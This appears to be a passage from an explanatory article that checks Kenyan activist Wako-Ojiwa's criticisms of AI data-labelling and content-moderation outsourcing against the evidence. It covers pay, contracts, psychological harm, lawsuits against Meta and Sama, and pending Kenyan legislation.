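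In June 2025 Wako-Ojiwa told Hendrix that a national policy on outsourcing was going through public participation, a process Siasa Place had spent ten years teaching young people to use. She thought the draft still leaned towards business.

Three months earlier, Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, a Nigerian who moderated TikTok content for the outsourcing firm Teleperformance in Nairobi, had died. Fairwork, relying on press reports, wrote that Olubunmi had no work permit and that managers had refused to give the ticket home provided for in the contract. These reports do not establish a cause of death. Fairwork named Siasa Place among the groups that came together in response, along with the African Content Moderators Union, Techworker Community Africa and the Data Labelers Association, but did not describe what each did.

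### The worker groups

In 2025, Wako-Ojiwa described to Hendrix several organisations for digital workers. The communication workers' union, COWU, had a branch for moderators and other digital workers, and was linked to COTU, the national trade union federation. Data annotators had formed the Data Labelers Association. KUGWO, a union for gig workers, was still being set up. She did not mention the African Content Moderators Union, which the 2023 meeting had resolved to create.

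The Africa Tech Workers Movement brings people from these different kinds of work together. Siasa Place's *Tech Workers* dates the idea to November 2024 and says that the members include both fixed-location and remote workers. The movement is separate from the similarly named African Tech Workers Rising, which UNI Global Union's *Organizing for justice in the digital supply chain* describes as a campaign for a binding agreement with technology companies on living wages, safe jobs and the right to organise. Wako-Ojiwa put more emphasis on changing Kenya's Employment Act. She also praised the movement for "already thinking regionally", which makes sense if employers can respond to pressure in Nairobi by moving to Uganda.

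Wako-Ojiwa said that workers are "at the forefront" and that organisations such as Siasa Place and Oversight Lab support them, partly behind the scenes. The groups' leadership supports her account. Richard Mathenge, who spoke for the moderators' union in 2023, had worked on ChatGPT, and Michael Geoffrey Asia, secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, had labelled pornography for an AI company. Still, the movement's page is on Siasa Place's project site, so the organisation has some influence over how the movement presents itself. Outside supporters have the practical advantage of not needing a job from an outsourcing firm. Wako-Ojiwa said that companies had blacklisted many workers and that some had gone back to abusive employers because they could find no other work.

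When Hendrix asked what success would look like, she answered "worker-centered". She hoped businesses would listen to the people who have done this work, especially about its effects on mental health, before the same technology reaches every other industry. She was also unsure how long some of the jobs would last, and said that moderators wondered whether their work would still exist by the time the courts finished with their cases.

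The workers' groups were more visible than Siasa Place in 2026. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes a membership drive at the Nairobi Arboretum that was one of the Data Labelers Association's largest events. The association wants better pay, mental health care, and an end to the strict confidentiality agreements that stop labellers from talking about their work. In July, gig workers asked the government to change three clauses of a business bill that they said favoured foreign investors over Kenyan workers, Kipruto reported in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. In November, Nabiswa reported in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers were still trying to hold someone accountable for conditions they called exploitative.

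## Her criticisms of AI outsourcing in Kenya and the evidence on them

Two years earlier, in November 2024, Wako-Ojiwa had made many of the same complaints on the American programme *60 Minutes*. Lesley Stahl interviewed her in Nairobi, along with former employees of Sama and former workers for Remotasks, which belongs to the American company Scale AI. Wako-Ojiwa spoke about pay, contracts, the law and companies' habit of moving elsewhere. The programme's accusations about trauma came from the workers.

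Her most striking remark, and the hardest to check, was that the work was "like modern day slavery because it's cheap labor", according to Rev's transcript, *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*. When Stahl reacted with surprise, Wako-Ojiwa repeated that it was cheap labour. Low pay alone is not slavery. International law defines forced labour as work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not offered to do voluntarily, and Wako-Ojiwa herself said that somebody would always take these jobs. Her comparison of the work to sweatshops with computers instead of sewing machines is more accurate.

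The workers gave better grounds for the accusation when they said recruiters had deceived them. Advertisements described the jobs as call-centre work. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan expected to translate but had to review footage of dismembered bodies. Former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for forced labour and human trafficking, among other things, and both companies deny wrongdoing.

### Pay

Wako-Ojiwa put average pay at $1.50 to $2 an hour. Naftali Wambalo, a former Sama worker, said the $2 was before tax. An earlier TIME investigation, drawing on internal documents, found that Sama's labellers on OpenAI work took home between about $1.32 and $2, so her range is about right.

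CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* adds that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker, according to documents the programme reviewed. Workers received $1.50 to $2 of that, or 12 to 16 per cent. The rest had to cover offices, equipment, managers, counselling and other costs, but Sama would have made a profit on each worker paid $2 unless those costs reached $10.50 an hour. Sama replied that it paid a fair wage for the region. Meta and OpenAI said they were committed to safe conditions, including fair wages and access to counselling.

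Newer evidence partly supports Sama. Fairwork (2025) confirmed that the company paid its East African workers reliably and above the legal minimum. Sama's lowest monthly salary in Kenya rose that August to 30,805 shillings ($238), or about $1.38 an hour for a 40-hour week. But Sama's living-wage calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants, and Fairwork found the salary too low by independent estimates that include them. So the wage may be fair for a single person but not for a parent like Wambalo, who has two children.

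Sama may not be the worst payer either. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 data workers. In the previous month, the women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main platform or outsourcing firm, and the men 26,107. Both averages are below Sama's minimum, although WageIndicator did not adjust them for hours. After adjusting for hours, it found that 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned WageIndicator's Living Tariff, which covers the cost of living plus work expenses such as internet access and power.

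WageIndicator ran its small, voluntary survey with the Data Labelers Association during a wave of layoffs. Two in ten men in that survey means about six people. After Sama refused to let Fairwork visit its sites or survey the whole company, Fairwork interviewed only 32 workers, some of whom it found through unions and worker groups. Neither sample can give a reliable average for the industry, but both suggest that a legal wage often does not cover a worker's costs.

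Wako-Ojiwa also said that American companies were doing things in Kenya that they "wouldn't do at home". This is plainly true of pay, since $2 an hour is well below the American federal minimum of $7.25. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes court papers that put moderators' pay at about $2.20 an hour in Kenya and $18 to $20 elsewhere. Lower living costs explain some of that gap, but not why a moderator in Nairobi should get a misleading job description or less psychological care.

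### Contracts and unpaid work

Wako-Ojiwa told Stahl that she had seen contracts for a month, a week or even days, "which is ridiculous". At Sama, Fairwork found training contracts of up to ten days, followed by fixed-term contracts that lasted as long as the project. Fairwork counted this as an improvement on 2023, but Sama had not kept its promise to make one-year contracts the default. Some workers had casual contracts, without the paid leave and private health insurance that the others received. Her description therefore fits some of Sama's workers, but probably not most of them by 2025.

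Longer contracts gave workers little security. Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years. Between contracts it "benched" workers, who waited without wages or benefits for a renewal that might not come. Workers told Fairwork that fear of being benched made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. Some also said they had not been paid for meetings or for correcting their work, and Sama changed its overtime policy to count both as working time.

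Fairwork gave Sama three points out of ten, down from five in 2023. It withholds a point when it lacks evidence that a company meets a standard, so a missing point does not prove a violation. Fairwork also became stricter about commitments. It awarded points for them in 2023, but two years later it could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 commitments.

Work on Remotasks, which paid by the task, was even less secure. Several workers told *60 Minutes* that the site would close accounts just before payday, citing policy violations. The company replied that it had paid for all work done "in line with our community guidelines". That does not answer the complaint, since the company itself decided which work met the guidelines.

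### Psychological harm

Wambalo said he had spent eight hours a day looking at killings, suicides and child abuse, and that the work had damaged his marriage. Nathan Nkunzimana, another plaintiff, said a psychiatric evaluation had proved that "we are all sick". Sama said fully licensed professionals had provided counselling. The workers called the counselling woefully inadequate.

Some moderators were almost certainly harmed, but it is harder to say how many. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers* cites a study in which 27 per cent of the moderators surveyed reported significant distress, including anxiety and post-traumatic stress. This does not contradict Nkunzimana, since people who sue over an injury are more likely to have one than moderators in general. What caused each plaintiff's condition, and whether better care would have prevented it, are questions for the trial.

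Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023, but its workers may still have seen such material. In the new suit that Muthoni reported in August 2026, 30 former workers say they had to label sexual and violent footage, some of it from Meta's smart glasses, to train AI. One of them, called MAE in the court papers, says that when he protested, Sama gave him a confidentiality agreement to sign. If the workers are right, people who label such footage face the same danger as moderators, and a law that protects only moderators would miss many of the people at risk.

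### What the Employment Act covers

Stahl asked whether Kenya had no labour laws. Wako-Ojiwa replied that the law was about 20 years old and "doesn't touch on digital labor". The Employment Act of 2007 was 17 years old at the time, and it does not mention outsourced or platform work.

The Act still protects some data workers. It covers anyone employed for wages or a salary, including a moderator with a contract at Sama, and Sama cited it when announcing redundancies in 2026. The main dispute for these workers is whether Meta was also their employer. In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, a review of three lawsuits, Nothias explains that a labour judge treated Meta as the "true employer", partly because the moderators used Meta's software. The judge did so before any trial, so Meta can still contest the point.

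Wako-Ojiwa's criticism applies much better to people who work through sites like Remotasks. They would first have to persuade a court that a series of paid tasks amounted to employment, probably in a case against a company with no office in Kenya.

### Do companies leave when workers gain protection?

Wako-Ojiwa said changing Kenyan law would not be enough. She told Stahl that when Kenyans push for protection, many companies "shut down and they move to a neighboring country". On this view, Kenya and its neighbours have to raise their standards together to avoid losing jobs to one another.

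The closure of Remotasks in March 2024 fits the first half of her claim. CBS News reported that the site shut down in Kenya as workers started to complain publicly. The timing suggests a connection, but Scale AI may have had other reasons, such as less demand for the work. Kenya had passed no new protections for workers. The company also didn't have to move anything to a neighbouring country, because it could close accounts in Kenya and keep accepting workers elsewhere.

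Sama's layoffs fit less well. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Meta had ended a major contract and that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. The cuts removed about a third of Sama's Kenyan workforce. According to MAE, information about the smart-glasses project leaked, and Sama threatened staff over confidentiality and then declared their jobs redundant. Both accounts could be true if Meta left because of the leak, but its reason is not known. Again, no new labour protection preceded the decision.

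Evidence from an earlier case is also mixed. When Meta closed its moderation hub at Sama in 2023, it gave the work to Majorel, another outsourcing firm operating in Nairobi. In 2025, after the Kenyan lawsuits had begun, the press reported that Facebook moderators were working in Accra, Ghana. This is the closest match to her argument, though Ghana is on the other side of the continent from Kenya.

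President Ruto said Sama had planned to move to Uganda to escape lawsuits. That could be a reason to move, but wages would not have been much of one. Fairwork's figures put Sama's lowest monthly salary at $266 in Kampala and $247 in Gulu, both higher than in Kenya.

The threat can be effective even if few companies carry it out, because a government will hesitate to regulate if it believes the threat. This supports Wako-Ojiwa's call for reform across borders. But the client, not the outsourcing firm, made the decision that put 1,108 people out of work. Requiring the client, for example, to give notice or contribute to severance pay would have helped those workers more than identical labour laws in Kenya and Uganda.

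### The case for the jobs

Wako-Ojiwa told Stahl that Ruto needed to create at least a million jobs a year, which she called "a very tight position to be in". But she objected that Kenyans were not asking whether the opportunities were good.

CBS put youth unemployment as high as 67 per cent, close to the 68 per cent she later gave Hendrix for the whole country. Fairwork cites a World Bank estimate of 11.9 per cent for Kenyans aged 15 to 24. Much of the difference is probably due to how unemployment is defined. The standard international measure counts people as unemployed only if they have no work, are available for it and are looking for it. Someone who sells vegetables for a few hours a week counts as employed, and someone who has given up looking is not in the labour force. The 67 per cent figure makes sense only if it includes many such people. That makes it a poor measure of unemployment,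 but the World Bank estimate is an equally poor guide to how many young people would accept a job at Sama.

The government wants far more of this work. *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (Etyang, 2026) reported that the Cabinet approved the national outsourcing policy on 30 June 2026. The Cabinet expects the policy to create thousands of quality jobs, and cites Kenya's English speakers, convenient time zone and growing digital infrastructure as advantages. In Kenya News Agency's *New policy targets 700,000 jobless youth*, Shadrack Mwadime, a senior labour official, said the policy would also provide a framework for protecting workers.

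A bad job can be better than none, and Nkunzimana said he took his because he had a family to feed. But the industry is small next to the problem. Sama's 3,000 or so Kenyan workers are less than half of one per cent of the 700,000 young people in the agency's headline. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, rejects the choice between jobs and rights, saying "There's a way to achieve both" in *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2024). She is right that honest recruitment and proper counselling would cost a client like Meta little, though large pay rises could well send some work elsewhere.

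### Slow courts

In June 2025 Wako-Ojiwa complained to Hendrix that the cases had dragged on for more than two years, despite some "magnificent wins". Daniel Motaung, a South African former moderator, had sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. The larger group, now 187 people, sued in March 2023. In June 2023 a judge ordered Meta to provide them with medical and psychiatric care. Mediation began that August but failed, and Mutemi accused the companies of stalling.

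Meta also contributed to the delay by arguing that it could not be sued in Kenya. That dispute lasted until September 2024, when the Court of Appeal let both cases proceed. The larger group wants $1.6 billion in compensation, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Her complaint about the courts is still partly justified, because they delayed the trial by postponing further rulings in February 2026, according to Capital News' *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*.

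Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that the court, in its April rulings, ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, and several witnesses for Sama and the safety authorities to face cross-examination. O'Hanlon had stated that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing moderators, which the plaintiffs call misleading. Her evidence could strongly affect whether Meta counts as an employer. The court had not yet set a hearing date, almost four years after Motaung sued.

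Her claim about blacklisting is also part of the litigation. The plaintiffs allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire people who had worked for Sama. A written instruction or Majorel's hiring records could settle whether this is true, but it remains an allegation. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that in November 2026 the campaign group Oversight Lab called for compensation and for investigations into the companies.

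### A bill that recognises digital work

Parliament has considered a bill that would do part of what Wako-Ojiwa asked for, but in a form her allies oppose. Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) reproduces the text sent to the Senate. The bill would extend the definition of an employee to people who work remotely or on site for an outsourcing firm. The firm would have to supply their equipment and answer "any claim" about their contracts, and could not defend itself by saying another company had benefited from the work.

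As Perrigo pointed out, this is the opposite of the protection that Ruto promised outsourcing firms in December 2024. Perrigo also wrote that the bill explicitly protects the firms' clients, such as Meta. The published text is less direct. It does not explicitly bar workers from suing the client as well, but it defines the employer as whoever signed the contract, which would give Meta a strong argument against such suits. Mutemi thinks the existing cases could continue regardless, because they rest on constitutional rights.

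Ruto also spoke as if the law had already changed, and he may have mixed up two bills. EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) describes an act that he signed two days later, which has the same name as the outsourcing bill but mainly concerns banking and other business laws. The Senate did not pass the outsourcing bill until 7 August 2025. Five days later, workers' leaders held a press conference at Siasa Place to oppose it. They said the Senate had ignored four memoranda from them, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025).

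Oversight Lab and 35 others then asked the High Court to stop the bill. Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed their petition as premature because the National Assembly could still amend or reject the bill (Lawi, 2026, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*). A separate proposal, *The Employment (Amendment) Bill* (Mzalendo), has been at second reading since February 2024. Neither bill appears to have become law by late 2026, so the gap Wako-Ojiwa described on television remains.

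The government's draft AI policy, published in July 2026, is closer to her position. It proposes written contracts, psychological support and a duty to limit workers' exposure to disturbing material. Employers would have to disclose what they pay workers, and the government would compare it with international rates. ITWeb Africa reports that the draft also extends accountability to the global companies that commission the work, whereas the Senate's bill places it mainly on the outsourcing firm. Consultation closed on 4 August. The policy will not bind companies unless Parliament or a regulator turns it into rules.

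### Whether the work will last

Delay matters more if moderation jobs disappear before the cases end, a worry Wako-Ojiwa had raised with Hendrix. She pointed out that companies were already reducing the human part of the work. CBS, by contrast, said of AI work in general that "humans in the loop will always be needed" because new devices and inventions would need labelling.

These predictions are about different work. A new product may need people to label its data even if software takes over most of the moderation on Facebook. CBS's argument also doesn't cover how many people companies will need, or where. Nine in ten respondents to WageIndicator's survey were worried about their future, and the layoffs at Sama had already shown that one client can end a thousand jobs in Nairobi while demand for labelling continues elsewhere. If their occupation disappeared, the moderators could still win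 compensation for past harm, but a ruling on how companies must treat moderators would come too late to protect many of them.
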